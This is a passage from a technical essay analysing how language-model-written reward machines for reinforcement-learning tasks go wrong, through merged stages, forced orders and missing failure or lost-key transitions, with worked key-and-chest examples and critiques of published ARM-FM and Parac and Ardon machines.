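If the event is instead "holding a key", which stays true after the agent picks one up, the machine counts the same key twice. The agent reaches the blue key at step 4, and the machine moves to "one key". At step 5 the agent is still holding the key, so the guard is true again and the machine moves to "both". The agent then reaches the chest at step 16. Fetching only the red key and going to the chest also takes 16 steps, so the agent has no reason to prefer either key, and its choice will depend on its exploration.

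Skipping the second key saves only two steps and raises the return by about 2%. An agent whose value estimates are slightly off may well keep fetching both keys, and different training runs may produce different behaviour. If the pickup were repeatable, the agent could drop the blue key and pick it up again, at one step each. It would then reach the chest at step 18, the same step as when it fetches both keys, so neither route would earn more reward.

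Whether an event is momentary or lasting depends on the code that detects it, and its name can be misleading. In the labelling code that Creus Castanyer and colleagues print for one of their tasks, the function `got_y_key` sounds momentary, but it returns true at every step while the agent is carrying the yellow key. Their machine for that task uses a different event for each colour, so nothing counts twice. A machine that merged the two key stages based on the event names would have the fault just described.

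The same difference matters in two of Parac and Ardon's environments. In MiniWorld-Pickup, collected objects vanish, so a machine for the task with all six objects could count the two red ones. In GeoGrid, objects stay in place, so an agent could reach the same count by visiting the red triangle twice and skipping the red circle.

Merging two stages usually forces a choice between their transitions. Suppose a model merges "no key" with "red". In the correct table, `got_blue` leads from "no key" to "blue" and from "red" to "both", but the merged state can have only one next state for that label. If it is "both", the blue key alone is enough. If it is "blue", the agent must take the blue key before the red one. An agent that takes the red key first gets stuck, because reaching "both" then requires a second red pickup, which can't happen.

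Merging two states joined by a paying transition does the most damage, because the transition becomes a self-loop that still pays. In the key-and-chest machine, the only such pair is "both" and "done". If the merged state isn't terminal, every opening of the chest pays 1. The lid falls shut when the agent walks away, so the agent can step off and back and collect again every two steps. The return is

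$$\frac{0.99^{18}}{1 - 0.99^2} = 41.9$$

if the episode has no time limit. If the merged state instead keeps the terminal status of "done", the episode ends when the agent picks up the second key, before any reward, and the agent has nothing to learn from.

Intermediate rewards make this fault easier to make because they add more transitions that give reward. Suppose a machine gives 0.1 when the agent first holds a key, using a lasting event, and the "no key" and "one key" states are merged. The agent then receives 0.1 on every step on which it holds a key. From step 4 onwards, the discounted return is 0.1 × 0.99⁴ / 0.01 = 9.6. Completing the task would give only 1 and end these rewards, so the agent picks up the blue key and then avoids the chest.

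### Two published machines

Mergers of this kind also turn up in machines that researchers have used in training. Creus Castanver and colleagues print the machines that GPT-4o wrote for ARM-FM, with their event code. One is for UnlockToUnlock, a grid-world task in which the agent needs a yellow key for one door, finds a red key behind it, and opens a second door to reach the goal room. Leaving out the two transitions for lost keys, the machine as printed is:

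| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `u0` | `got_y_key` | `u1` | 0.1 |
| `u1` | `door_y_opened` | `u2` | 0.2 |
| `u2` | `got_r_key` | `u3` | 0.1 |
| `u3` | `door_r_opened` | `u4` | 0.2 |
| `u4` | `entered_goal_room` | `u5` | 0.3 |
| `u4` | `got_ball` | `u5` | 1 |

No transition leaves `u5`, so the machine can reward entering the room or getting the ball, but never both. The test from the start of this section confirms that a state is missing. The continuation {`got_ball`} should give a reward of 1 after "entered the room" and no further reward after "got the ball", yet both histories end in `u5`.

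How much this matters depends on where the ball is, which neither the listing nor the event code specifies. The code for `entered_goal_room` checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, under a comment that calls this an "example check". The ball is most likely inside that room, since the last locked door leads there. In that case the agent receives the 0.3 reward when it enters and misses the reward of 1, unless the ball is within reach of the doorway. If the ball were somewhere else, an agent in `u4` would fetch it and never receive the 0.3. A correct version would have a separate state for "in the room, no ball yet", with a transition on `got_ball` that gives a reward of 1.

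The other machine is for KeyCorridor. According to Farama's documentation page *Key Corridor*, the agent has to pick up an object behind a locked door, and the key is hidden in another room. The episode ends when the agent picks up the correct object or runs out of time. The machine as printed gives a reward of 0.1 for standing in the purple doorway without a key, 0.2 for getting the key, 0.25 for standing in the purple doorway with it, and 0.5 for the event `opened_red_door`, which leads to the last state. The code for that event requires the agent to stand in the open red doorway, so the machine reaches its last state before the agent has picked up the object. This is the same defect as the missing chest stage, where the agent collects both keys and stops.

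The published code also contains a function, `reached_goal`, that no transition uses. It could be left over from an earlier version that had a final stage. It wouldn't have detected success in the documented task anyway, because it checks for a goal square and the task ends with a pickup.

Creus Castanver and colleagues report that agents trained with these two machines earned near-perfect reward on their tasks, while all the baselines failed. The machines probably worked because ARM-FM adds their reward to the environment's own. Farama defines that environment reward for KeyCorridor as 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the step limit used, given only on success. The printed training algorithm doesn't end the episode when the machine reaches its last state, so an agent that the machine had led to the red doorway could still earn between 0.1 and 1 for the pickup.

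An agent trained on the machine alone would have no such backup. It could collect the full 1.05 in the red doorway and would have no reason to go further. Parac and Ardon work in that setting, since their recorded episodes include no environment reward, so a missing last stage would determine what the agent learns.

KeyCorridor is also one of the tasks on which a person intervened. The model's first machine was too sparse, so the person advised it to define intermediate rewards, possibly for crossing doors or entering new rooms. The purple-doorway stages look like the result of this advice. A sparse machine can still be correct. The door in KeyCorridor is locked, so the agent needs the key anyway, and a machine that rewarded only the final pickup would accept the right traces. The advice fixed the intermediate rewards but left the end of the machine one stage short, at least in the printed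 version. The missing stage may have gone unnoticed because training succeeded.

### Why models leave stages out

The prompt may be one cause of wrongly merged stages. Creus Castanver and colleagues instruct the model to use as few states as possible and to make the reward dense, but these demands conflict because each intermediate reward usually needs its own stage. It is reasonable to ask for the smallest correct machine, which exists and is unique up to the names of its states by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. But to find it, the model has to identify which histories lead to the same result under every continuation. Shelat and colleagues describe this as a harder reasoning problem than listing valid transitions, and they required only correctness, not the smallest size, when scoring their models' automata. A model that can't reliably identify safe mergers, but is told to merge, will sometimes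 merge the wrong states.

No study discussed here has varied this instruction by itself, so its effect is a guess.

Free order probably adds to the problem, because it makes the correct machine large. If the agent can collect $n$ distinct items in any order, the machine needs a state for every subset of them, which is $2^n$ states. Two keys give the four unfinished states of the key-and-chest machine, and six objects would give 64. Under the rule "reds before blues before greens", the same six objects need only ten. A language model that has to write out 64 states may take a shortcut, most obviously by counting items, which is safe only if no item can count twice.

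Models can also make errors when the instruction leaves stages implicit. For example, "Open the drawer" doesn't mention that the drawer is locked. Parac and Ardon deal with this by describing the environment's physical constraints to the model, so that it can include such preconditions. The opposite omission also happens in KeyCorridor. Farama gives the mission as a single sentence, "pick up the" followed by an object, which doesn't mention a key or doors. The printed machine has stages for the key and doors but lacks the pickup, the only step the mission names. A model that concentrates on working out the unstated steps may omit the stated one, though one machine is thin evidence for a pattern.

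### Surplus states

Too many states are a much smaller problem than too few. Splitting "both" by which key came last leaves the best route unchanged, and the only harm is slower learning. An agent that stores separate estimates for each pair of position and automaton state has to cover five unfinished states instead of four, and what it learns about the walk to the chest in one of the split states doesn't carry over to the other. In ARM-FM, the agent receives a numerical encoding of each state's description, so it could apply much of what it learns in one surplus state to another with a similar description. States that no trace reaches don't affect learning.

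Some states that the test marks as surplus are worth keeping. If a drawer can't open until the agent unlocks it, a stage for unlocking changes nothing as long as every label is right. But a vision-language model may label a locked drawer as open. Parac and Ardon point out that a machine with the unlocking stage can't jump to the accepting state on such a false label.

### How the defect shows in training

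An agent trained on a machine with missing stages usually looks successful. In the key-and-chest task without key stages, the machine's reward climbs quickly to 0.914 and stays there, but the agent follows the instruction in none of the episodes. Detecting this failure requires a measure of success that doesn't come from the machine. Creus Castanver and colleagues plot both the machine's reward and the success rate for UnlockToUnlock. The machine's reward rises first, and once the agent reliably collects it, the success rate climbs steeply. With a missing stage and no reward from the environment, the success rate would stay low after the machine's reward had levelled off.

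A return that is too high is also a warning sign. In the key-and-chest room, the best legitimate return is 0.835, so an agent earning 0.914 must have found a route that the instruction doesn't allow. This check works only if the best legitimate return is known, which is rare in larger environments.

High machine reward with low success doesn't prove that a stage is missing, because a faulty event function can produce the same result. To find the cause, one can compare the labels from an episode that the machine accepted with the instruction. When the trace contains only `opened_chest`, the error is probably in the machine if the agent did open the chest, and in the labelling if it didn't.

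Much of this checking can be done before any training. A short program can list the shortest label sequences that a machine accepts. The correct key-and-chest machine has two: `got_red`, `got_blue`, `opened_chest`; and `got_blue`, `got_red`, `opened_chest`. The machine without key stages has only `opened_chest`, so a person who has read the instruction will see that the keys are missing. For the printed KeyCorridor machine, every sequence in the list would end with `opened_red_door`.

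## What happens when the automaton demands an order the task does not?

A task automaton may require two steps in a fixed order when the instruction allows either order. Every episode it accepts still follows the instruction, but some episodes that follow the instruction earn no reward. The fixed order therefore tends to lower the agent's return, and the size of the loss depends mostly on whether the events can happen again. A missing stage has the opposite effect, because the automaton then accepts episodes that don't follow the instruction.

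### Chains and lattices

A machine for $k$ steps in a fixed order is a chain of $k + 1$ progress states, one for each number of completed steps from none to all. A machine that allows any order needs one for every subset of the steps, $2^k$ in all. These subsets form a structure called a lattice. The key-and-chest machine contains a small one, with "no key" at the bottom, "red" and "blue" side by side, and "both" at the top.

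| Free steps | Chain states | Lattice states | Chain transitions | Lattice transitions | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 32 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 5 | 80 | 120 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 6 | 192 | 720 |

The lattice has $k \cdot 2^{k-1}$ transitions because each of the $k$ steps is missing from half of the $2^k$ subsets, and each of those subsets needs a transition for it. A hazard adds one more line per progress state. With six keys instead of two, the key-and-chest machine would take 192 + 64 + 1 = 257 lines, while a chain would take 14. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) calls the modelling of such large machines "tedious and error-prone", referring to modelling done by people.

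No study discussed here has tested why a language model would write the chain, but the format of the answer probably contributes. The model writes one transition per line between states numbered `u0`, `u1`, `u2`, and after a line that ends in `u1`, the easiest next line is one that starts in `u1`. English also lists items in some order even when the order doesn't matter, as in "the red key and the blue key". In a lattice, several lines have to end in the same state. With six items, every state in which the agent has three of them has three incoming transitions, so the model must reuse a state number that it may have introduced dozens of lines earlier. Even when GPT-4o only had to copy ten-state machines from a full description, it made mistakes in 9 of 30.

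A chain is also easy to overlook in review because each of its lines makes sense and the order it requires is a correct way to do the task. The error shows up in a list of the shortest accepted sequences, which has one entry for the chain and two for the correct machine.

### What the fixed order costs

Here is the key-and-chest machine with the red key forced first, without its three lava lines:

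```
(u0, u1, got_red, 0)
(u1, u2, got_blue, 0)
(u2, uA, opened_chest, 1)
```

The best route is now red, blue, chest, which takes 10 + 8 + 12 = 30 steps instead of 18 and is worth 0.740 instead of 0.835. If the model had put the blue key first, the chain would not have lengthened the best route, because the shortest route already collects that key first. The instruction contains no distances, so a model can't determine from it alone which order is shorter. If the agent's starting place varies between episodes, the best order may vary too.

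The agent can lose much more than 12 steps. Suppose it picks up the blue key first, at step 4, because that key is nearer. The chain has no transition for `got_blue` from `u0`, so the machine stays there. At step 12 the agent takes the red key and the machine moves to `u1`. At step 18 the agent opens the chest, which completes the instruction, but it receives no reward. The machine is still in `u1`, which it can leave only on `got_blue`, and the room has no second blue key, so the agent cannot earn a reward in the rest of the episode.

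This dead end exists because the pickup can't happen again. The table shows what the same chain does with other kinds of events.

| Kind of event | Blue first, then red, then chest | Best route under the chain |
|---|---|---|
| One-off pickup | no reward | 30 steps, 0.740 |
| Momentary but repeatable, such as standing on a coloured square | the agent must go back to blue: 4 + 8 + 8 + 12 = 32 steps, 0.725 | 30 steps, 0.740 |
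| Lasting, such as "holding the blue key" | 18 steps, 0.835 | 18 steps, 0.835 |

With lasting events, the machine catches up by itself. At step 12 the agent holds both keys and the machine moves to `u1`. At step 13 the agent is still holding the blue key, so the machine moves to `u2`, well before the agent reaches the chest. A chain of $k$ lasting conditions needs at most $k - 1$ extra steps to catch up, regardless of the order in which the agent met them.

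### Learning with a chain

The dead end makes the task harder to learn. In the correct machine, "no key" implies that both keys are still in the room. In the chain, `u0` covers both the case where the blue key is still there and the case where the agent has already taken it. Only one of these cases can still lead to a reward, but an agent that sees only its position and the machine's state can't tell them apart. Its value estimates average over both, weighted by how often each occurred in training. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies, because position and machine state together don't determine what can happen next.

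A stricter chain that went to "failed" when the agent took the blue key first would be easier to learn from. The episode would end at step 4, and `u0` would again imply that both keys are in place. The best route would still take 30 steps. In MiniWorld-Pickup, Parac and Ardon prompt the model to include such transitions when a task specifies a strict order, so a model that misreads a free order as a strict one would write this version there.

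Early in training, the agent has nothing to learn from until it completes the task by chance, so it matters how often that happens. If random exploration were equally likely to collect $k$ one-off items in any order, a chain would reward only one in $k!$ of the episodes in which the agent collects them all. For two keys, that fraction is half. It is probably lower in the key-and-chest room, because the blue key is much closer to the start.

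Long tasks leave little room for an unneeded ordering constraint, because they can be hard to learn even with a correct machine. Li, Klassen and colleagues, in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, introduced the GeoGrid task of visiting all six objects, reds before blues before greens. At least one of 5,000 random trajectories completed the task, but the average return rounded to 0.00. Agents trained on the correct machine's reward alone also scored 0.00, while agents given extra rewards for progress through the machine scored 0.94. Six objects can be visited in 720 orders, of which 8 satisfy the colour rule. A chain, which fixes a single order, would accept only one of those 8. Progress rewards would help an agent with a chain too, but they would guide it into the chain's order.

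The same error can enter through preferences. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses an automaton to rank pairs of trajectories, then trains a reward function on the rankings. One of its scores counts the subgoals the agent completed in the correct order and subtracts a small penalty for the distance to the next one. Suppose one agent fetches the blue key and stops, while another walks four steps towards the red key and stops. The correct automaton ranks the first agent higher because it has completed a subgoal. Under the red-first chain, neither agent has completed a subgoal, and the second ranks higher because it is 6 steps from the red key while the first is 8 steps away.

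### Evidence from looser machines

In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024), Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues compared strict and loose reward machines built with a planner, a program that works out sequences of high-level actions from a description of what each action requires and changes. The first kind of machine allows a single sequence, the second allows a single plan with some steps in any order, and the third allows every plan. They prove that the best policy under the third kind is never worse than the best policy under the second, and that the best policy under the second is never worse than the best policy under a machine for one of that plan's sequences. This is because any behaviour that completes the task under the stricter machine also completes it under the looser one.

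Their experiments used CraftWorld, a Minecraft-like grid of 41 by 41 cells, with ten maps for each of three tasks. In one task, the agent builds a bridge from either wood and iron or wood and grass. In all three tasks, agents with the loosest machine earned the most reward and agents with a single sequence earned the least. The relevant gap is between a single sequence and a single plan with freely ordered steps, because the loosest machine also lets the agent choose materials.

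The loosest machine was the most flexible, but agents using it learned more slowly in every task. Part of the reason may be that it keeps separate states for different orders even when the agent ends up with the same items. This gives 8 progress states instead of 6 for the bridge, but would give 1,957 instead of 64 for six items that can be collected in any order. A machine with one fixed order gives the agent less to learn than one that allows every order, so it can speed up training if the order is right. The risk is choosing the wrong order. On one map, where the task was to collect gold or a gem, the agent with the loosest machine finished in 60 steps, while an agent restricted to getting gold by way of an iron bridge had not managed the task after 10 million training steps.

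### Three tasks that Gemma never got right

The three robot-arm tasks that Gemma failed in every single-machine run were opening the drawer and the window, closing and locking both, and putting the cube in the drawer and opening the window. Parac and Ardon point out that these tasks have multiple valid orderings. Gemma's prompt included the instruction that the machine "must handle all valid orderings" of independent sub-goals.

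Free order alone doesn't explain the failures. The six-object GeoGrid task leaves the order within each colour free, and Gemma got it right in ten runs out of ten. Li and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 could write the GeoGrid machines from a description without any special training. Sorting the 12 tasks by two properties gives a clearer picture:

| | One fixed order | Some steps in free order |
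|---|---|---|
| Momentary events | 59 of 60 runs correct (6 tasks) | 18 of 20 (2 tasks) |
| Lasting conditions that the agent can undo | 10 of 10 (1 task) | 0 of 30 (3 tasks) |

Gemma handled tasks with either free order or reversible conditions, but failed whenever a task had both. This pattern is only suggestive, because the whole bottom row comes from one environment and one of its cells holds a single task. Parac and Ardon do not print the failed machines, so any explanation has to be inferred from the prompts and scores.

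One possible explanation is the amount the model has to write. The prompt calls for a separate stage for each precondition, and a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so the drawer has the stages locked, unlocked and open. The window has the same three, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The six-object task has ten progress states but needs only 12 forward transitions, plus some to failure if early visits count as mistakes. The drawer and window need 24, because the agent can reverse every change, and 40 if the machine also covers steps on which both change at once.

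Another candidate is a conflict between two of the prompt's rules. The first allows the guard of a backward transition to test only whether the condition that led to the current state has stopped being true. The second requires guards out of the same state to be mutually exclusive. In a machine for the drawer alone, the open state has one backward transition, with the guard "drawer not open", and both rules hold. In the single machine for the drawer and window, the state "both open" needs two backward transitions, with the guards "drawer not open" and "window not open". If the drawer and window are both shut, both guards are true. The model can prevent this only by adding a second condition to a guard, which breaks the first rule. The conflict never arises in GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, because their events are momentary and need no backward transitions.

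The test itself may account for some of the failures. Suppose Gemma wrote a machine that handled opening the drawer first or the window first, but had no transition for both opening on the same step. The expert's machine might accept a trace in which both open at once. The test would then count the two machines as different, although a one-armed robot is unlikely to produce that trace. *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that two reward machines for the same task may differ on label sequences that no trajectory in the environment produces. Parac and Ardon mention no filter for such sequences.

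In the task "close the open drawer and window, then re-engage both locks", "then" literally means that the agent must shut both before locking either. If the expert's automaton lets the agent shut and lock the drawer before turning to the window, the literal reading would impose an order that the expert's automaton does not require.

If Gemma did write chains for these tasks, the agent would have lost little. The conditions stay true once met, so a chain would catch up within a few steps after the agent finished in the wrong order. The zeros in the table are a poor measure of the harm the machines would have done. Printing the 30 failed machines would answer most of these questions, as would testing a task with more items in free order, since the six-object task never leaves more than two free at a time.

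### One small machine for each subgoal

The prompt that asked for separate machines differed from the single-machine prompt in only one paragraph, and it got all 30 runs of these three tasks right. The method for combining the machines, the *cross-product*, comes from work by Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) on reward machines for teams of cooperating agents. If machine $i$ has the transition function $\delta_i$, the combined machine has the states $(u_1, \dots, u_k)$ and moves on a label $\sigma$ by

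$$\delta\big((u_1, \dots, u_k), \sigma\big) = \big(\delta_1(u_1, \sigma), \dots, \delta_k(u_k, \sigma)\big).$$

Every small machine reads the same label and changes state independently of the others, so they can finish in any order without anyone writing out the possible orders. The combined machine accepts when all of them are in accepting states and fails when any of them fails. For six keys, there are six machines, each encoding "this key, then the chest" in four lines, including its lava transitions. The model writes 24 lines instead of 257, and the program builds the lattice.

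Splitting a task into separate machines is valid when the task consists of requirements that can be checked separately. Parac and Ardon's prompt defines two sub-goals as independent if neither has to come before the other and neither's events constrain the other. A constraint that holds throughout the task has to go into every machine. If only the red-key machine had the lava transitions, lava would go undetected once that machine had accepted. The agent could take the red key, open the chest, and then cross lava on the way to the blue key without failing.

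Splitting a task into separate machines can lose part of it when the subgoals interact. If "red key", "blue key" and "open the chest" each get their own machine, the three together accept opening the chest at any point, even before the agent has the keys. In this room the agent would still go blue, red, chest, because that is the shortest route through all three. But an agent that started one step from the chest would open it first and then fetch the keys, in 1 + 6 + 8 = 15 steps, while any route that follows the instruction would take at least 25.

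Two machines can also advance on the same event. In Parac and Ardon's task "pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball", separate machines for the two balls would both accept at the first pickup. Used-up materials cause a similar problem. In CraftWorld, building a bridge and making a stick both consume wood. If a task requires the bridge and the stick, one piece of wood advances both machines, but the agent can use it only once. An instruction with "or" needs a different acceptance rule, since only one machine has to finish.

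The cross-product also leaves the agent with as much to learn as before. The two key-and-chest machines combine into nine progress states, including the finished one, while the hand-written table has five. The combined machine has more because it also records which of the two machines has already registered that the chest is open. In Levina and colleagues' experiments on collecting and delivering boxes, ordinary reward machines for more than five boxes exceeded the available memory. They instead keep a list of the remaining subgoals and learn one policy for each, so the number of policies grows in proportion to the number of subgoals. The agent chooses the order using a separate estimate of the steps still needed. Without a signal that tied each policy to the length of the whole episode, the agents learned worse solutions overall. A simulated running robot, for example, learned to reach its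 leftmost target without slowing down for the next one.

### Asking for several orders

Another option is to ask the model for more than one order. In *LgTS*, Shukla, Gao and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 for several sequences of subgoals, which a program merged into one graph. In their example, the agent must pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal. The model returned a route using each key, a route that opens the door without a key, and a route that skips the door. A teacher algorithm then chose which step the agent practised next, favouring steps on which the agent was improving. The agent learned the route using the second key and spent little time on the others.

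The wrong routes in that example only added training time, because the environment itself requires the agent to fetch a key and open the door. In the key-and-chest room, only the automaton requires the agent to collect the keys. If one of the suggested sequences went straight to the chest, the agent would find that sequence first and keep using it.

Merging sequences can also create a path that skips a required item. Each node in the printed graph shows only the latest condition, such as "holding key 2". If "red, blue, chest" and "blue, red, chest" were merged this way, the graph would contain a path from the red key straight to the chest, and the agent would need only one key. To prevent this, each node has to name everything the agent has collected so far. Even then, a handful of sequences covers only part of a large lattice. With six items, there are 60 different transitions from three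 collected items to four, and each sequence contains only one of them, so covering the complete lattice takes at least 60 sequences.

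## What does an agent do when failure and lost progress are not recorded?

A task automaton can have every stage the task needs, in every valid order, and still fail to change state after a setback. If an event the instruction forbids, such as stepping on lava, has no transition, the agent will use it whenever it offers a shortcut. If a mistake that makes the task impossible to finish has no transition, the agent mostly wastes training time. The agent may also undo its own progress, for example by dropping a key, while the machine stays in the state "has key". The effect of this missing backward transition depends on whether the environment stops the agent from continuing without what it lost.

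### Why "never" needs a state of its own

An agent can collect both keys with or without stepping on lava. The continuation {`opened_chest`} then completes the task only if the agent has avoided lava, so by the Myhill–Nerode test the two histories need different states. No history that contains lava can end in success, so one state is enough for all of them. That state is absorbing because nothing leads out of it.

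A condition on the last transition can't replace this state. The guard `opened_chest and not on_lava` only checks the step when the chest opens, and the agent is never on lava at that step.

A reward of 1 for reaching the goal doesn't create a failure state. If stepping on lava leaves the automaton's state unchanged, "both" and `opened_chest` still give a reward of 1, whatever the agent walked through. The goal reward discourages stepping on lava only if doing so makes the goal unreachable, which requires a transition in the automaton.

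Published definitions differ in whether they include a rejecting state to record failure. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) defines an accepting state but no rejecting state, though it allows an ordinary state with no exit, which serves the same purpose. Parac and Ardon make both states optional. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) requires both, and includes an example machine for fetching coffee without stepping on decorations. In each of the machine's two unfinished states, stepping on a decoration triggers a transition to the rejecting state and gives a reward of 0.

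### A shortcut across the lava

Suppose a strip of lava one square wide runs between the two keys and comes within three steps of the start. Getting from the blue key to the red key takes 8 steps around the lava or 2 steps across it. Crossing the lava therefore shortens the route to the blue key, the red key and then the chest from 18 steps to 4 + 2 + 6 = 12.

A model that omits the lava rule leaves out the four lines containing `on_lava`. A label without a line leaves the state unchanged, so the machine rewards a path across the lava like any other path. The agent earns 0.99¹² = 0.886 by crossing and 0.835 by going around, so it learns to cross. If the lava destroyed the agent, the omission would do no harm, because the agent could not reach the chest afterwards.

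The agent still takes the 12-step route across the lava when only the line `(u2, uR, on_lava, 0)` is missing, because it crosses after taking the blue key. When only one of the other three lines is missing, it still goes around, because crossing in those states doesn't shorten the task.

Listing the shortest accepted sequences exposes missing stages and forced orders but not this defect, because the machine without lava lines has the same two shortest sequences as the correct one. A better test inserts the forbidden event before each label in these sequences, one position at a time, and checks that the machine rejects each result. For the key-and-chest machine, this gives six traces, which together cover all four lava lines.

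The same point affects Parac and Ardon's equivalence check, which compares "minimal" accepting sequences. They don't define the word. The check catches a missing failure transition if "minimal" means that the machine accepts no shorter prefix of the sequence, but would miss it if "minimal" means that no label can be deleted. In the second case, the high scores on the tasks with a prohibition would be weak evidence that Gemma wrote the prohibition correctly.

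### How much risk the agent accepts

A failure state that pays 0 is enough to stop an agent from stepping on lava deliberately. It doesn't stop the agent from taking chances. Suppose that a narrow path now leads through the lava, and that on its first step the agent slips off with probability $p$. From the blue key, the safe route takes 14 more steps and the narrow path 8. The agent prefers the narrow path if

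$$(1-p)\,0.99^{8} > 0.99^{14}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 1 - 0.99^{6} \approx 5.9\%.$$

In this case, the risk an agent will accept depends only on how many steps it would save. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance per step that the episode ends without reward, so an agent will accept a risk of failure of nearly 6% to save 6 steps, and 39% to save 50.

A penalty lowers the threshold. If failure pays $-c$, the agent takes the narrow path when

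$$p < \frac{0.99^{8} - 0.99^{14}}{0.99^{8} + 0.99\,c}.$$

| Penalty for failure | Highest risk of lava the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.50% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

The instruction is "never", but any finite penalty enforces only "rarely". A very large penalty can also make the agent better off not attempting the task. Suppose that even the safest route carries some risk of slipping at about step 5. With a penalty of 100, the task has a negative value once that risk exceeds about 0.9%, and the agent does better by standing still for a return of 0.

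Researchers assign different rewards to failure. The coffee machine gives a reward of 0, while the reward formula in the 2026 journal article by Parac and colleagues subtracts 1 when the machine enters the rejecting state. Both papers also add shaping rewards, which reward the agent for moving closer to the accepting state. Shaping assigns a potential of minus infinity, or in practice a large negative number, to any state from which the goal is unreachable, so it adds a heavy penalty to any transition into failure. If the language model left out that transition, the agent doesn't receive the penalty.

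A machine could also penalize the agent for entering lava without changing state. In this room, the agent still gains by crossing if the penalty is below about 0.055. A larger penalty deters it, but the right size depends on how much the shortcut saves. After taking the penalty, the agent can still open the chest and collect the full reward.

### When failing is cheaper than finishing

Designers sometimes penalize the agent for every step so that it finishes sooner. If a failure state ends the episode, it also ends the penalties. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discounting, the best route through the key-and-chest task incurs 1.8 in penalties and earns a reward of 1, for a total of −0.8. Walking into lava three steps from the start gives a higher total of −0.3, so an agent that learns well will do that instead.

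| Agent's position | Finish the task | Step on the nearest lava |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 | −0.3 |
| blue key, with the blue key | 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 | −0.1 |
| red key, with both keys | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | −0.1 |

The agent gets more reward by failing than by finishing whenever finishing would take over 10 steps more than failing, because the penalty for 10 steps equals the reward for reaching the goal. Only an agent that already has both keys would do better by continuing, and a trained agent wouldn't collect both.

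The chest becomes the better choice from the start if the penalty for entering "failed" is above 0.5, the goal reward is above 1.5, or the step penalty is below 0.067. The designer can also let the episode continue after a failure. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that entered the lava would then keep accumulating step penalties until its total reached −10. Parac and Ardon's episodes end at the rejecting state, so this fix isn't available there, but their prompt specifies a reward of 0 on intermediate transitions and includes no step penalty. The machines that Creus Castanyer and colleagues print have no step penalty either. The problem arises when someone adds a step penalty to a machine written without one.

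### Mistakes that make the task impossible

An agent can ruin a task without breaking any rule. In one XLand-MiniGrid task, a blue pyramid and a purple square combine into a red circle, but a yellow circle in the room can make the task unsolvable. The environment's rules replace one of two neighbouring objects with a new one and remove the other, so a wrong combination presumably uses up an ingredient. A machine without a transition for this failure stays in the same state, waiting for a red circle that can no longer appear.

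The machine still gives the correct reward, since an impossible task gets no reward either way, but the agent wastes training time. If an episode may last 200 steps and the agent ruins the task at step 10, the remaining 190 steps can't teach it how to finish. The machine's state also covers both solvable and ruined situations, the same problem that makes some episodes hopeless under a forced order. An agent that can see that the ingredient is missing can tell the two apart by itself.

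Step penalties reverse the effect here too. Without a failure state, an agent that ruined the task would be penalized 0.1 per step until the limit, which gives it a strong reason to avoid the mistake. With a failure state that ends the episode, ruining the task early might result in the smallest total penalty.

Parac and colleagues define the rejecting state as "unrecoverable failure", which covers both forbidden events and tasks that can no longer be completed. Their validity test compares the machine's final state with how the environment ended the episode. If the episode hit a dead end but the machine did not reach the rejecting state, a failure transition is missing. If the machine rejected an episode that was still open, it has an unnecessary failure transition. The test requires an environment that reports failure itself, so it would have nothing to compare against in the key-and-chest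 room, where only the automaton forbids lava.

None of the six machines that Creus Castanyer and colleagues show in their paper has a failure state. Their tasks, as described, contain no prohibitions except those that XLand-MiniGrid's rules imply, so the training results give little evidence of how well a model writes failure states.

### The dropped key

Creus Castanyer and colleagues do report a missing backward transition. In UnlockPickup, the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and picks up a box in the next room. The first machine that GPT-4o wrote didn't cover the agent dropping the key after picking it up. A person asked for a transition for this loss of progress, the model added it, and the agent solved the task. The new transition leads from "has key" back to the start state and pays −0.1, which cancels the 0.1 for picking up the key. (A backward transition that takes back too little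 causes a different problem, a reward cycle.)

The first machine lacked the transition, even though the generator's prompt lists `drop` among the agent's actions and the critic's checks for edge cases and setbacks cover this kind of gap.

If an agent drops the key while the machine stays in "has key", the reward it can still earn depends on the environment. In UnlockPickup the next reward is for opening a locked door, so the agent has to go back for the key to earn it. The machine gives no reward for the second pickup, since it is already in "has key". In ARM-FM the agent also receives a description of its current stage, so it would be following directions for the door without having the key.

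This situation would be common early in training. The agent has six actions, so a random choice drops the key one time in six if the square ahead is free. After ten random steps, the agent still holds the key in only about 16% of cases, but a machine without the backward transition stays in "has key" until the door opens or the episode ends. Most of what the agent learns about "has key" therefore comes from steps when it doesn't have the key.

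In the key-and-chest room, where nothing is locked, the machine would reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose that the agent could drop keys, and that the instruction meant it to have both at the chest. The agent has just picked up the red key, but it dropped the blue one three steps back. Fetching the blue key and then walking to the chest takes 12 steps, for a discounted reward of 0.99¹² = 0.886. A machine with no backward transition is already in "both", so it gives a reward of 1 at the chest even without the blue key. Walking straight there takes 6 steps, for a discounted reward of 0.99⁶ = 0.941, so the agent leaves the blue key behind.

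Another machine in the same paper shows that the omission can be harmless. The printed KeyCorridor machine has no transition for a lost key, but the agent trained with it still earned near-perfect reward, because the locked door won't open without the key whether or not the machine records its loss. The printed DoorKey, UnlockToUnlock and BlockedUnlockPickup machines do have transitions for a lost key.

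In BlockedUnlockPickup, a ball blocks the door, and the machine gives the agent a reward of 0.2 for picking up the ball. If the agent puts it back in the same place, the door is blocked again, but the machine stays in the later stage. The machine advances when the agent holds the ball, but the stage should depend on whether the doorway is clear.

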